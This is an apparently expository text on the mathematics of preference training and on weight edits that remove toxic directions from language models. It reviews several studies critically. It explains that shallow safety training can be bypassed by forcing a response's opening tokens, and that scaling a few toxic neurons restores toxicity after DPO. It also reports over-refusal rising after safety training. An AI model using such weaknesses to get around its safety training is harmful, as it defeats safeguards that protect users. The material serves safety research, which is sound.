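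The coefficient β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the divergence here uses natural logarithms. The best possible distribution is

p*(y|x) = p_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for r and put the result into the objective, which becomes β ln Z(x) − β KL(p‖p*). Only the second term depends on p, and it is highest when p equals p*.

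Suppose that every safe response has the same reward and every unsafe response a reward that is lower by g. Training to the optimum then multiplies the odds of an unsafe response by exp(−g/β). In the noisy neighbour example, the unsafe mass is 0.15. With a gap of 6 and β = 1, it falls to

0.15 × e⁻⁶ / (0.85 + 0.15 × e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.0004

or about 0.04 per cent. Roughly one reply in 2,300 would still be an insult.

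If the two civil replies get equal rewards, preference training keeps them in their original proportion. A real reward model will usually score one higher. In the last two columns below, the first reply's reward is 1 higher than the second's, and the insults' rewards are 6 lower than the second's.

| Reply | Reference model | Equal civil rewards, β = 1 | Unequal, β = 1 | Unequal, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
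| "That sounds exhausting…" | 0.60 | 0.706 | 0.867 | 0.992 |
| "Your building…" | 0.25 | 0.294 | 0.133 | 0.008 |
| "Stop whining…" | 0.10 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | almost 0 |
| "No wonder…" | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | almost 0 |

A lower β suppresses the insults further, but it also nearly eliminates the good advice about quiet hours.

### Why the unsafe mass stays above zero

An exponential is never zero, so p* gives some probability to every response that the reference model could produce. That includes unsafe responses, because a softmax with finite logits gives every response a nonzero probability. The unsafe mass could therefore reach zero only if the reward gap were infinite, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that people never prefer the unsafe response, even by mistake. If they prefer it in 1 comparison out of 100, the gap is only 4.6, and the unsafe mass in the example is still 0.18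 per cent with β = 1. If they prefer it in 1 out of 10, the unsafe mass is still 1.9 per cent.

The remaining option is to let β go to zero, but the optimum then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. The chatbot gives that same response to a prompt every time, even if it is unsafe and the reward model scored it highest by mistake. With any other settings, unsafe responses keep some probability, so the ill-behaved component in Wolf and colleagues' theorem can still exist.

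Real training also stops far short of the optimum. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, using a β of 0.001 and four kinds of safety reward, each between 0 and 1. Under the formula for the optimum, a reward gap of 1 would divide the odds of an unsafe response by e¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 435 digits. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model still gave unsafe responses to 3 of 313 harmful requests, down from 150. The formula is only a rough guide here because the training algorithm, GRPO, rescales the rewards, but the observed change is clearly much smaller than the theoretical one.

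GRPO also runs out of unsafe responses to learn from. It samples several responses to the same prompt, four here, and compares each reward with the group's average. If all four rewards are the same, GRPO has no basis for favouring any response. About half the groups contain an unsafe response when the unsafe mass is 15 per cent, but fewer than 1 in 500 do when it is 0.04 per cent. Sun and colleagues discard the easiest prompts for this reason.

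### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same theoretical optimum as RLHF without a separate reward model. It solves the formula for p* to express the reward as β ln(p/p_ref) plus a term that is the same for all responses to a conversation. That term cancels when the program compares two responses. If y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other one, then

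DPO loss = −ln σ( β ln[p(y_w|x)/p_ref(y_w|x)] − β ln[p(y_l|x)/p_ref(y_l|x)] )

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose the preferred reply is "That sounds exhausting…", the other is "Stop whining…", and β is 1. The loss is 0.69 before training. If training raises the preferred reply's probability from 0.60 to 0.70 and lowers the other's from 0.10 to 0.01, the loss falls to 0.08.

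However, the loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two replies. If training halves the civil reply's probability to 0.30 and cuts the insult's to 0.005, the loss is 0.10, which is almost as good. The other two replies share the remaining 0.695, and one of them is also an insult. A developer therefore needs enough different pairs to cover the responses that might gain probability.

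If the safe response wins every comparison in the data, the loss keeps falling no matter how wide the gap between the safe and unsafe responses grows. The length of training, as well as β, then determines how much probability remains on unsafe responses.

### Refusal as the safe response

Haldar and colleagues describe preference data as samples from an aligned distribution D⁺ and an unaligned distribution D⁻. For harmful requests, D⁺ consists of refusals and D⁻ consists of responses that comply. This distinction differs from the one between civil and rude conversation. Courteous, well-organised instructions for building a bomb belong to D⁻, even though a toxicity classifier would probably give them a low score.

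For harmless requests, the contrast between the better and worse response depends on the data. In ordinary preference data, both responses answer the question, and one is better. In what Haldar and colleagues call compliance-refusal data, the unaligned response to a harmless request is a refusal, so the same refusal can be right for one user and wrong for another. Neither kind of data is designed to teach a chatbot not to insult someone who complains about a neighbour.

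Penalising unnecessary refusals matters because safety training tends to increase them. Sun and colleagues measured refusals on three sets of harmless prompts, including many that resemble harmful ones. A 7-billion-parameter model refused an average of 4.7 per cent of these prompts before safety training and 47.7 per cent after it. When the training also rewarded the model for answering harmless prompts, the average was 22.3 per cent.

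### Losses as estimates of a divergence

Two other methods, KTO and BCO, don't need pairs. They use responses with a label of aligned or unaligned, and they train the quantity r = β ln(p/p_ref) to distinguish the two groups:

KTO loss = average over D⁺ of [1 − σ(r − z₀)] + average over D⁻ of [1 − σ(z₀ − r)]

BCO loss = −average over D⁺ of ln σ(r − δ) − average over D⁻ of ln σ(δ − r)

Here z₀ and δ are reference values that the program estimates during training. Haldar and colleagues prove that, at the optimum,

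KTO loss = 1 − TV(D⁺, D⁻)

BCO loss = ln 4 − 2 JS(D⁺, D⁻)

TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, computed with natural logarithms. If D⁺ is the expert and D⁻ is the anti-expert from the three-token example with "kind", "neutral" and "insult", TV is 0.55 and JS is 0.20. The lowest possible losses are then 0.45 for KTO and 0.99 for BCO.

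The KTO loss equals 1 minus the difference between the average of σ(r − z₀) under D⁺ and its average under D⁻. Since σ lies between 0 and 1, this difference is largest when σ is 1 for every response that is more likely under D⁺ and 0 for every response that is more likely under D⁻, and it then equals the total variation distance between D⁺ and D⁻. For BCO, the loss is lowest when σ(r − δ) equals the probability that a response came from D⁺, assuming both groups are equally common.

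These ideal values of r also determine the ideal chatbot. For BCO it is

p*(y|x) ∝ p_ref(y|x) × [p⁺(y|x)/p⁻(y|x)]^(1/β)

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities under D⁺ and D⁻. This is the DExperts rule with α = 1/β, applied to whole responses and built into the weights. With β = 1, the three tokens get the same probabilities as under DExperts. KTO's ideal chatbot gives zero probability to every response that is more typical of D⁻ than of D⁺, so in theory KTO could remove the unsafe mass completely.

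No real chatbot can reach that point. The proof assumes that r can take any value for any response, but p and p_ref must each add up to 1. In the noisy neighbour example, the civil replies already have a total probability of 0.85, so training can't multiply all their probabilities by more than 1/0.85. At β = 1, the highest reward they can all share is 0.16, but KTO's optimum requires an infinite reward. The divergences are therefore lower limits that the losses may not reach in training. The theorem also doesn't establish how close a finite network with limited data will come.

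Haldar and colleagues add that, as β approaches zero, the ideal chatbot spreads its probability evenly over the aligned responses, but their own formula for BCO instead puts all the probability on the response with the highest ratio of p⁺ to p⁻, which is "kind" in the three-token example.

For DPO, they prove only that the loss is at least −2m × TV, where m is the largest absolute value of r. This bound gives no information because the DPO loss is never negative. They believe DPO moves probability towards aligned responses in the same way as the other methods, but they don't prove it.

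A simple argument supports their belief if the two responses in each pair are independent draws from D⁺ and D⁻. Given responses a and b, the odds that a is the aligned one are p⁺(a)p⁻(b) to p⁺(b)p⁻(a). The DPO loss is lowest when the reward gap equals the logarithm of these odds, which happens when r is ln(p⁺/p⁻) plus a constant. DPO and BCO then have the same ideal chatbot. If the two methods give different results in practice, the course of training or the data is a more likely cause than their theoretical optimum.

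Haldar and colleagues also propose a method of their own, KLDO, with the loss

KLDO loss = −average over D⁺ of r + ln(average over D⁻ of exp(r))

The minimum of KLDO's loss is −KL(D⁺‖D⁻), the negative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This divergence was chosen after several were compared on pairs of bell curves moved further and further apart. The quantity that DPO estimates levelled off first, while the Kullback-Leibler divergence kept growing. KLDO's loss can therefore fall without limit, a risk that LOT avoids by using the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

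### Separation of harmful and harmless prompts

To measure how far preference training moves the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts apart, Haldar and colleagues trained five models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters on compliance-refusal data. They used the Bhattacharyya distance between the two groups of hidden states, which is 0 for identical groups and grows as the overlap shrinks. Their preprint gives these distances:

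| Model | Before training | DPO | KTO | BCO | KLDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.10 | 2.91 | 3.71 | 6.50 | 5.75 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.01 | 3.67 | 4.06 | 3.43 | 4.42 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.76 | 2.91 | 10.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.10 | 2.02 | 5.01 | 8.94 | 5.98 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.17 | 4.10 | 4.25 | 11.77 | 9.19 |

The distance increased in 19 of the 20 cases. BCO and KLDO usually produced the largest increases, though BCO came last on Llama 2. Llama 3.2 and Mistral have the same starting distance and the same starting value on a second measure of clustering, which may be a copying error.

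The groups were already partly separate before training. Under the usual definition of the distance, a value of 2.10 means an ideal classifier would confuse the two groups at most 6 per cent of the time. Harmful and harmless requests differ in subject and vocabulary, and a base model represents those differences without safety training.

The choice of data mattered as much as the choice of loss. When Haldar and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on ordinary preference data instead of compliance-refusal data, all four methods gave distances between 2.5 and 2.9, and KLDO did no better than DPO. Compliance-refusal data raised the distance by 15 per cent for DPO, 27 per cent for KTO, and about 130 per cent for BCO and KLDO.

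A likely reason is that every refusal in the compliance-refusal data was the same sentence, "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request." Training had to make this sentence probable after harmful prompts and improbable after harmless ones, which required the network to distinguish clearly between the two types of prompt internally. With more varied refusals, or with partial answers to borderline questions, the separation might be weaker.

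Haldar and colleagues prove that a simple classifier can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the response probabilities of a model at the optimum. The proof doesn't establish that the model's hidden states form separate clusters, so the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

### Change in the first few tokens

One can also break down the divergence between a chatbot and its reference model by position in the response, comparing the two models' next-token probabilities at each position given the same text so far. These per-position divergences, summed over each response and averaged over the chatbot's own responses, equal the divergence between the two response distributions. They show where in a response the output has changed, regardless of how DPO or another method changed the network.

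Qi and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls such a change "shallow". Once a response begins with "Sorry, I cannot", even a base model tends to continue the refusal, so training has little to change in the later tokens. Anyone who can force a different opening may therefore get around the training.

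A toy example shows why training favors a shallow change. Suppose a model begins its response to a harmful request with either "Sure" or "I cannot", then either complies or refuses. The reward for refusing is 6 higher than the reward for complying, and β is 1.

| | Starts with "Sure" | Refuses after "Sure" | Refuses after "I cannot" | Unsafe mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 5% | 98% | 86% |
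| Best change to the opening alone | 3% | 5% | 98% | 5% |
| Full optimum | 32% | 96% | over 99.9% | 1.5% |

At the full optimum, the model nearly always refuses, even after "Sure". But changing the opening alone achieves 86 per cent of the possible improvement in the objective. The model then rarely starts with "Sure", so training on its own responses would give it few chances to learn to recover from that opening.

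Lyu and colleagues offer a further explanation, based on how the network learns. In ordinary fine-tuning, the gradient that raises a correct token's logit has size 1 minus the token's current probability, so it is 0.95 for a token with a probability of 0.05 but only 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99. If the base model, given the first few words of a refusal, already assigns the remaining tokens probabilities near 1, those tokens hardly change its weights. Lyu and colleagues prove that the same holds for DPO, at least at the start of training.

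Their measurements support a weaker version of this argument. For 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful response, they recorded the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each successive token. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off around 0.5, while the proof assumes values close to 1. A token with probability 0.5 still exerts half the maximum pressure, so near-certainty can explain only part of the concentration in the first tokens.

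### Attempts to extend the change

Lyu and colleagues propose training the model on refusals interrupted by a harmful fragment, so that it learns to return to refusing. The optimum in the toy problem includes this recovery, but shallow training does not teach it.

Sun and colleagues instead rewarded safe reasoning throughout the response. A grading model checked whether the reasoning identified the risk, the text was harmless, the answer agreed with the reasoning, and the refusal offered useful alternatives. When the researchers compared the trained model with the base model at each token position, the divergence stayed high throughout the reasoning and the answer on harmful prompts, but low on general prompts.

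A high divergence at later positions shows that the text has changed, but the change may not concern safety. The trained model writes a structured safety assessment before it answers, and new phrasing alone would raise the divergence. *EOPSA* (2026), for example, compares a model in training with its teacher model and classifies the tokens on which they differ. Safety-related tokens made up 29 per cent of these tokens and 48 per cent of the total divergence. The rest of the divergence came from function words and other matters of style.

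Better evidence for Sun and colleagues' approach comes from a benchmark that grades the reasoning and the final answer separately. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary GRPO and a single reward for safe responses, about 99 per cent of its answers were safe, but only 27 per cent of its reasoning passed. With the four rewards, the share of safe answers was the same, and 78 per cent of the reasoning passed. Two models can thus have almost the same unsafe mass in their final answers and differ greatly in how often their reasoning identifies the danger.

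Changing more of the response can also damage abilities unrelated to safety. Sun and colleagues try to prevent this by removing the part of each safety update that would make the model worse at general reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge fell slightly, from 65.5 to 64.8.

*SafeSteer* (2026) trains the model to match a teacher's probabilities only for a small set of safety-related tokens, because matching the whole vocabulary also changes the probabilities of tokens needed for other tasks. *EOPSA* also trains on fewer tokens by filtering out stylistic ones, and it attributes a decline in reasoning to training on the full sequence.

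*ShallowDefend* (2026) deliberately keeps the change concentrated. Its model first assesses the request, then produces a token that records its decision and controls the rest of the response. The aligned and unaligned versions diverge throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and then converge. The decision is based on more text than an automatic "Sorry" is, but the convergence suggests that the rest of the response would do little to correct a wrong decision.

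## Toxic directions and subspaces inside the network

The formulas for preference training describe the target response distribution, but not what changes inside the network. Several research teams have looked for directions in the hidden states that make toxic words more likely, and some have tried to delete those directions from the model. If toxicity occupied only a few directions, a developer could remove it with a small edit to the weights and no further training.

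### From hidden states to token odds

At the last layer, the network has an output vector e_w for each token w in the vocabulary. The token's logit is the dot product of this vector with the hidden state h, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. For any two tokens a and b, softmax then gives

ln[p(a)/p(b)] = (e_a − e_b) · h

Most networks rescale the hidden state just before this step, in which case the formula applies to the rescaled state. If a program adds αv to h, the new probabilities are

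p′(w) ∝ p(w) × exp(α e_w · v)

This has the same form as the optimum of preference training, with e_w · v in place of the reward. But e_w · v is fixed for each token, whereas a reward model can score the same word differently in different conversations. Adding a fixed vector at the last layer therefore works like a weighted word list. Adding it at an earlier layer can have an effect that depends on the conversation, because the later layers process the altered state.

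Projection is a way to remove a direction instead of adding one. If v has length 1, the part of h that lies along v is Ph = (v · h)v, and the program replaces h with

h − βPh

Setting β = 1 removes the entire component along v, and β = 0.5 removes half of it. For a linear subspace, Ph is the sum of h's components along several orthogonal directions.

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, and the first measures hostility. The output vectors are (−1, 0) for "kind", (0, 1) for "neutral" and (1, 0) for "insult". The hidden state is (1, 1) after a hostile conversation and (−1, 1) after a friendly one.

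| Conversation | Treatment | New hidden state | kind | neutral | insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | None | (1, 1) | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Hostile | Projection, β = 0.5 | (0.5, 1) | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Hostile | Projection, β = 1 | (0, 1) | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Hostile | Subtract (2, 0) | (−1, 1) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Friendly | None | (−1, 1) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Friendly | Projection, β = 1 | (0, 1) | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
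| Friendly | Subtract (2, 0) | (−3, 1) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 |

Projection cuts the probability of an insult by more than half after the hostile conversation but more than triples it after the friendly one. It deletes the first number whether that number is positive or negative, so it removes friendliness as well as hostility. Subtraction lowers the probability of an insult in both cases, but in the friendly conversation it also reduces the probability of the neutral word to almost zero.

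### Toxic neurons in GPT-2

Besides its attention heads, each layer of the network has a block of units called neurons, known as the MLP block (for multilayer perceptron). Each neuron has two vectors. The key vector k determines when the neuron responds, and the value vector v is what the neuron adds to the hidden state. The whole block adds

Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ · h)

The function f leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values close to zero. The result, mᵢ, is the neuron's activation.

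Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, searched for toxic value vectors in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each. They first trained a probe on about 560,000 labelled comments, which correctly classified 94 per cent of the validation comments. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. To see what each vector does, they listed the tokens whose output vectors have the largest dot products with it. The list for one vector in layer 19 includes swear words, "garbage" and "trash". The list for another includes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

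Subtracting these vectors makes the output less toxic. On 1,199 challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2's average Perspective toxicity score was 0.453. Subtracting the probe's direction from the last hidden state lowered it to 0.245, and subtracting the layer 19 vector lowered it to 0.305. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to about 23.5 in both cases.

Lee and colleagues also applied singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the few directions that account for most of a set of vectors, to the 128 vectors. The third direction favours words for women's bodies and the word "girlfriends". They attribute its gendered character to the dataset and the model. Removing this direction would also remove some of the model's ability to write about women.

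### DPO leaves the toxic neurons in place

The team then trained GPT-2 with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, and the average toxicity score fell to 0.208. The weights hardly changed, and each set had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means no change of direction. The toxic value vectors were still there, but their neurons had lower activations.

Lee and colleagues attribute this to a small shift in the hidden state. In their account, DPO slightly changed many neurons in earlier layers, and together these changes moved the hidden state away from the region that activates the toxic neurons, so DPO bypasses those neurons without removing them.

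To test the idea, Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by 10. The toxicity score rose back to 0.458, slightly above that of the original GPT-2, while perplexity stayed the same. This is good evidence that the trained model could still produce toxic text, but weaker evidence for the bypass. Lee and colleagues describe the change as enlarging the region where the neurons respond, but by their own formula, multiplying k by 10 doesn't change the sign of k · h, so the region's boundary stays the same. The neurons only respond about ten times as strongly inside it, which might make any model more toxic, whatever DPO had done to it.

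Another complication is that Lee and colleagues generated the toxic continuations in the training pairs by running PPLM, the older detoxification method, in reverse, guided by their own probe. DPO therefore trained the model to avoid text that the probe's direction had helped to create. If people had written the toxic examples, the change might have followed that direction less closely.

### A small share of the effect

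If DPO works mainly by suppressing toxic neurons, suppressing only those neurons should have most of the same effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this in four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. In each original model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO and changed nothing else. The table shows average Detoxify scores on the challenging prompts.

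| Model | Original | After DPO | Only 256 toxic neurons changed | Four groups of neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for 24 per cent of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and 2 to 17 per cent in the other models. Two earlier versions of the analysis put the share at 31.8 per cent (*Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*) and 4.9 per cent (*Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO*). The figure depends on the method and the model, but all the estimates are below a third.

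The rest of the effect comes from small changes across the whole network. After DPO, slightly more than half of all neurons moved the hidden state away from the probe's direction, and the others moved it towards it. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that moved it away into four groups, based on whether the value vector points with the probe or against it and whether the activation was positive or negative before training. Changing all four groups together had about as much effect as DPO, and sometimes more.

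This confirms that the effect is spread out, but it isn't evidence for four separate mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, each group contains about a quarter of the helpful neurons, as we would expect if two independent coin flips assigned each neuron to its group. The test also excludes neurons that move the model toward the probe's direction, so a stronger effect than DPO's is unsurprising.

Yang and colleagues then tried an edit that does not require DPO. They changed the activations of 55 per cent of the neurons by 1 per cent each, lowering those whose value vectors align with the probe and raising the others. Toxicity fell at least as much as after DPO in all four models, although the continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped less with the originals. A single direction can therefore strongly affect toxicity even when no small group of neurons controls it.

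### Why removing vectors is not enough

For example, suppose three neurons have the value vectors (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), where the first number measures hostility. Deleting the first neuron, which looks the most toxic, may not remove the hostility. If the other two each have an activation of 1, their second numbers cancel and they still add (1.2, 0) to the hidden state. A neuron with the value vector (−1, 0) also adds hostility when its activation is negative, even though its vector points away from hostility.

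Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, found such neurons in GPT-2 Medium and Qwen3-0.6B. When they reversed the value vectors that pointed away from the probe, the closest tokens were often swear words. Switching off the 500 most toxic neurons in each model lowered Detoxify scores by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in Qwen3. The other neurons can evidently still produce toxic text, but since 500 is about half a per cent of GPT-2's neurons, the test doesn't show how they do it.

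The alternative is to delete the direction itself from everything that neurons write. If P projects onto the toxic subspace and W is the matrix that holds a layer's value vectors, the edit is

W_new = (I − P)W

where I leaves a vector unchanged. In the example, the three value vectors become (0, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0, −0.8), and no combination of them can produce hostility.

### One toxic subspace per layer

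Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, edit the weights this way with a method named ProFS. They use the same kind of toxic and non-toxic text pairs as Lee and colleagues. At each layer, they subtract the non-toxic text's vector from the toxic text's vector, then use SVD to find the main directions among these differences. In one layer of GPT-2, the tokens closest to the first two directions are mostly swear words. The third and fourth directions relate to topics such as politics, so the edit leaves them unchanged.

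Before running SVD, Uppaal and colleagues remove the average direction of the non-toxic text, which mostly represents common words and punctuation. With this step, the edit reduced GPT-2's toxicity from 48.0 to 26.8 per cent and raised its perplexity from 29.7 to 32.5. Without it, toxicity fell to 9.9 per cent, but perplexity rose to 95 and the model produced nonsense.

DPO reduced toxicity to 36.4 per cent with 2,000 pairs, and ProFS reduced it further with 500. That comparison favours ProFS because DPO needs more data. When Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 using DPO on a larger dataset, its toxicity fell to less than 40 per cent of its original level, compared with 56 per cent for ProFS. In Uppaal and colleagues' own comparison, DExperts reduced toxicity to 13.9 per cent, but it produced less fluent text and needs extra models during generation.

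The most striking result concerns wrong labels. When Uppaal and colleagues swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels in half the pairs, ProFS worked about as well as before and DPO did not. The reason lies in the mathematics. If dᵢ is the difference vector for pair i, the first direction that SVD finds is the v of length 1 that maximises

Σ (dᵢ · v)²

Swapping a pair's labels reverses the sign of dᵢ, but squaring removes the sign. The first step of DPO instead averages differences between toxic and non-toxic text, so correctly and wrongly labelled pairs cancel out.

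This robustness has a drawback that Uppaal and colleagues don't discuss. A method that can ignore the sign of the labels finds an axis with toxicity at one end and its opposite at the other, and projection deletes both ends. This could make a model ruder in friendly conversations, like the one in the two-number example. Their toxicity test doesn't measure this effect because it used only prompts that provoke toxic text, where deleting the axis is most likely to help.

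### One subspace for all layers

Duan and colleagues argue that ProFS fails in many layers because those layers contribute little to toxicity and their difference vectors are mostly noise. In Qwen3-0.6B, the main direction in layers 21 and 22 points towards swear words. In the last layer it points towards "Conference", "Broadcasting" and "Historic". Their method, GLOSS, pools the layers in three steps:

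1. **Candidates.** The program runs 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model. At each layer it takes the differences between the outputs of the MLP block, removes the average direction and uses SVD to find several candidate directions.
2. **Ranking.** For each candidate from any layer, the program lists the closest tokens and counts how many are on a list of bad words. It keeps only candidates that score well above the average.
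3. **Removal.** The program combines the remaining candidates into a few directions at right angles to one another. It then projects this single subspace out of the MLP value vectors in all layers from a chosen point onwards.

The subspace is tiny. In Qwen3-8B-base, where a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, it has eight dimensions.

The argument that all layers share this subspace is partly sound. The main toxic directions of some neighbouring layers are nearly identical, which is good evidence for sharing between those layers. Duan and colleagues also took a direction from a middle layer, multiplied it by 100 and added it to the average hidden state of the first and last layers. The closest tokens became swear words. But because dot products add up, adding enough of any vector that points towards swear words will have this result, so the test doesn't show what the layers do with the direction.

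The next table gives the results for Qwen3-8B-base. The two toxicity columns show average Detoxify scores for the first 10 tokens of each continuation, one for RealToxicityPrompts and one for PolygloToxicityPrompts, which has longer prompts.

| Method | RealToxicityPrompts | PolygloToxicityPrompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.614 | 10.6 |
| Instruction to avoid harmful text | 0.343 | 0.510 | 10.6 |
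| Self-examination | 0.243 | 0.142 | 10.6 |
| DPO | 0.392 | 0.376 | 11.3 |
| ProFS | 0.317 | 0.388 | 12.5 |
| GLOSS | 0.253 | 0.134 | 11.4 |
| GLOSS without ranking | 0.298 | 0.314 | 15.2 |
| Random subspace | 0.462 | 0.589 | 13.8 |

The random subspace has as many dimensions as the toxic one and is orthogonal to it. Removing the random subspace had almost no effect on toxicity, so GLOSS doesn't reduce toxicity by damaging the model arbitrarily. Without the ranking step, both toxicity and perplexity were higher.

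On one of the six models, self-examination does slightly better than GLOSS on RealToxicityPrompts, and it doesn't change the weights. The model checks its own output, tries again up to three times if it classifies the text as harmful, and refuses to answer if the last attempt still fails. This takes more computation and sometimes leaves the user without an answer. GLOSS had lower toxicity scores on the other five models, but often only slightly. It also beat ProFS by at most 0.015 on three of the six models, which is weak evidence that a global subspace works better than separate ones.

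### What the deleted directions contain

The list of bad words used in GLOSS overlaps closely with what its test measures. The method keeps directions that point towards swear words, and Detoxify, which grades the output, scores profanity as toxic regardless of tone. A model could score much better by swearing less, yet be just as likely to answer a hateful remark with "Exactly." Duan and colleagues say another signal of toxicity could replace the word list, but their main results use the list.

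The directions also contain more than toxicity. For Llama-3.1-8B, the tokens closest to the second direction include "Male", "female" and "Female". For GPT-J, they include "males" and "Females". In Qwen3-0.6B, the main directions of the more toxic layers also point towards "kinda", "gotta" and "kidding". These informal words may appear because the non-toxic half of such training pairs comes from Wikipedia, at least in ProFS, so the pairs contrast formal with informal language as well as civil with abusive language. If so, the edit might make the model less likely to produce casual speech and some dialects, as older detoxification methods do with African American English. A control that removed a direction for informality would be more informative than one that removed a random subspace.

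Some models produced lower-quality text after GLOSS. For Qwen3-14B-base, a measure of how closely its text resembles a reference article fell from 0.486 to 0.378. In one published example, Qwen3-8B-base receives a prompt that breaks off just before a vulgar word and, after GLOSS, repeats "I'm not interested in your business" several times. Detoxify gives this output a toxicity score of 0.012, close to the ideal score of 0.

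All six are base models, without the training that teaches a chatbot to refuse. Duan and colleagues also report lower toxicity when automated attacks rewrite the prompts, but such attacks are designed to get around refusals, and base models rarely refuse. A test on a chatbot would need whole conversations, including friendly ones and polite requests for dangerous information.

### Readable and causal directions

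A direction that a probe uses to detect toxicity is not always causal, so changing the hidden state along it may not change how toxic the output is. For example, comments about women may attract more abuse than others, so a probe could do well partly by detecting that a text mentions women. Changing that part of the hidden state would change the subject of the reply but might not change its tone.

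Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, make this objection to methods that rely on average differences between toxic and non-toxic text. They look for causal directions from the start:

1. The model continues 2,000 prompts that have toxicity scores above 0.5, and a classifier scores each complete continuation.
2. The program masks one token at a time and scores the text again. A token counts as toxic if the score falls far enough without it.
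3. For each toxic token, the program computes the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the last hidden state. The gradient is the direction in which a small step raises the token's probability fastest.
4. SVD finds the main directions among these gradients, and during generation the program replaces each last hidden state h with h − βPh.

Masking judges a word by its effect on the whole continuation, so a harmless word can count as toxic if it completes an insult. But the gradient has a simple formula at the last layer. Leaving aside the rescaling of the hidden state, the gradient for a token y is

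e_y − Σ p(w) e_w

This is the token's output vector minus the average of all output vectors, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. The subspace therefore consists mainly of the output vectors of toxic words. It is certain to affect those words, but at this layer the method is close to using a word list compiled from the model's own text.

An influential direction is also not always worth removing, because the effect of projection depends on how much of the direction the hidden state contains as well as on how strongly the direction affects the output. After the hostile conversation in the two-number example, the gradient for "insult" is about (0.60, −0.47), which points towards hostility and away from "neutral", the other likely word. The hidden state (1, 1) has only a small part along this direction, so projecting out the direction lowers the probability of an insult only from 0.47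 to 0.41. Deleting the first number lowers it to 0.21.

With β = 0.5, the method reduced the toxicity of Mistral-7B, a base model, on the challenging prompts from 50.4 to 31.4 per cent, while perplexity rose from 7.7 to 9.2. Average accuracy on seven tests of language and reasoning stayed about the same. In a separate test of different strengths, perplexity rose sharply when β reached about 0.7. The toxicity of an instruction-tuned version of Mistral fell from 39.3 to 25.9 per cent, with a larger rise in perplexity, from 9.0 to 12.2.

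The method barely reduced toxicity on GPT-2 Medium, from 54.3 per cent to 53.9. Singh and colleagues suggest that small models don't represent enough detail for this kind of control. That can't be the whole explanation, because they measured 24.5 per cent toxicity for a ProFS version of the same model. The gradient directions may have been wrong for GPT-2.

Singh and colleagues also tried a version that makes stronger changes only when a classifier predicts toxic text. On Mistral-7B, it had a toxicity of 28.6 per cent and a perplexity of 8.6, both better than with constant projection. This version also avoids most of the trouble with friendly conversations, because they rarely trigger the stronger changes.

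Directions that predict toxicity often also affect it. Lee and colleagues and Yang and colleagues trained their probes by ordinary classification, and subtracting the probe directions lowered toxicity in every model the two teams tried. It is harder to change only the unsafe behavior. None of these experiments compares the edited model's distribution with p_safe, the original distribution without its unsafe responses. Perplexity on Wikipedia text would hardly change if a model stopped giving blunt advice or started giving everyone the same bland reply.

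### Suppression and removal

A method that makes toxic text less likely removes toxicity if it disables the parts of the network that produce such text, and only suppresses it if those parts still work. The difference matters most when someone else controls the prompt or the weights, because suppression may be easy to reverse. DPO clearly only suppressed toxicity in GPT-2, since changing seven key vectors brought the toxic text back.

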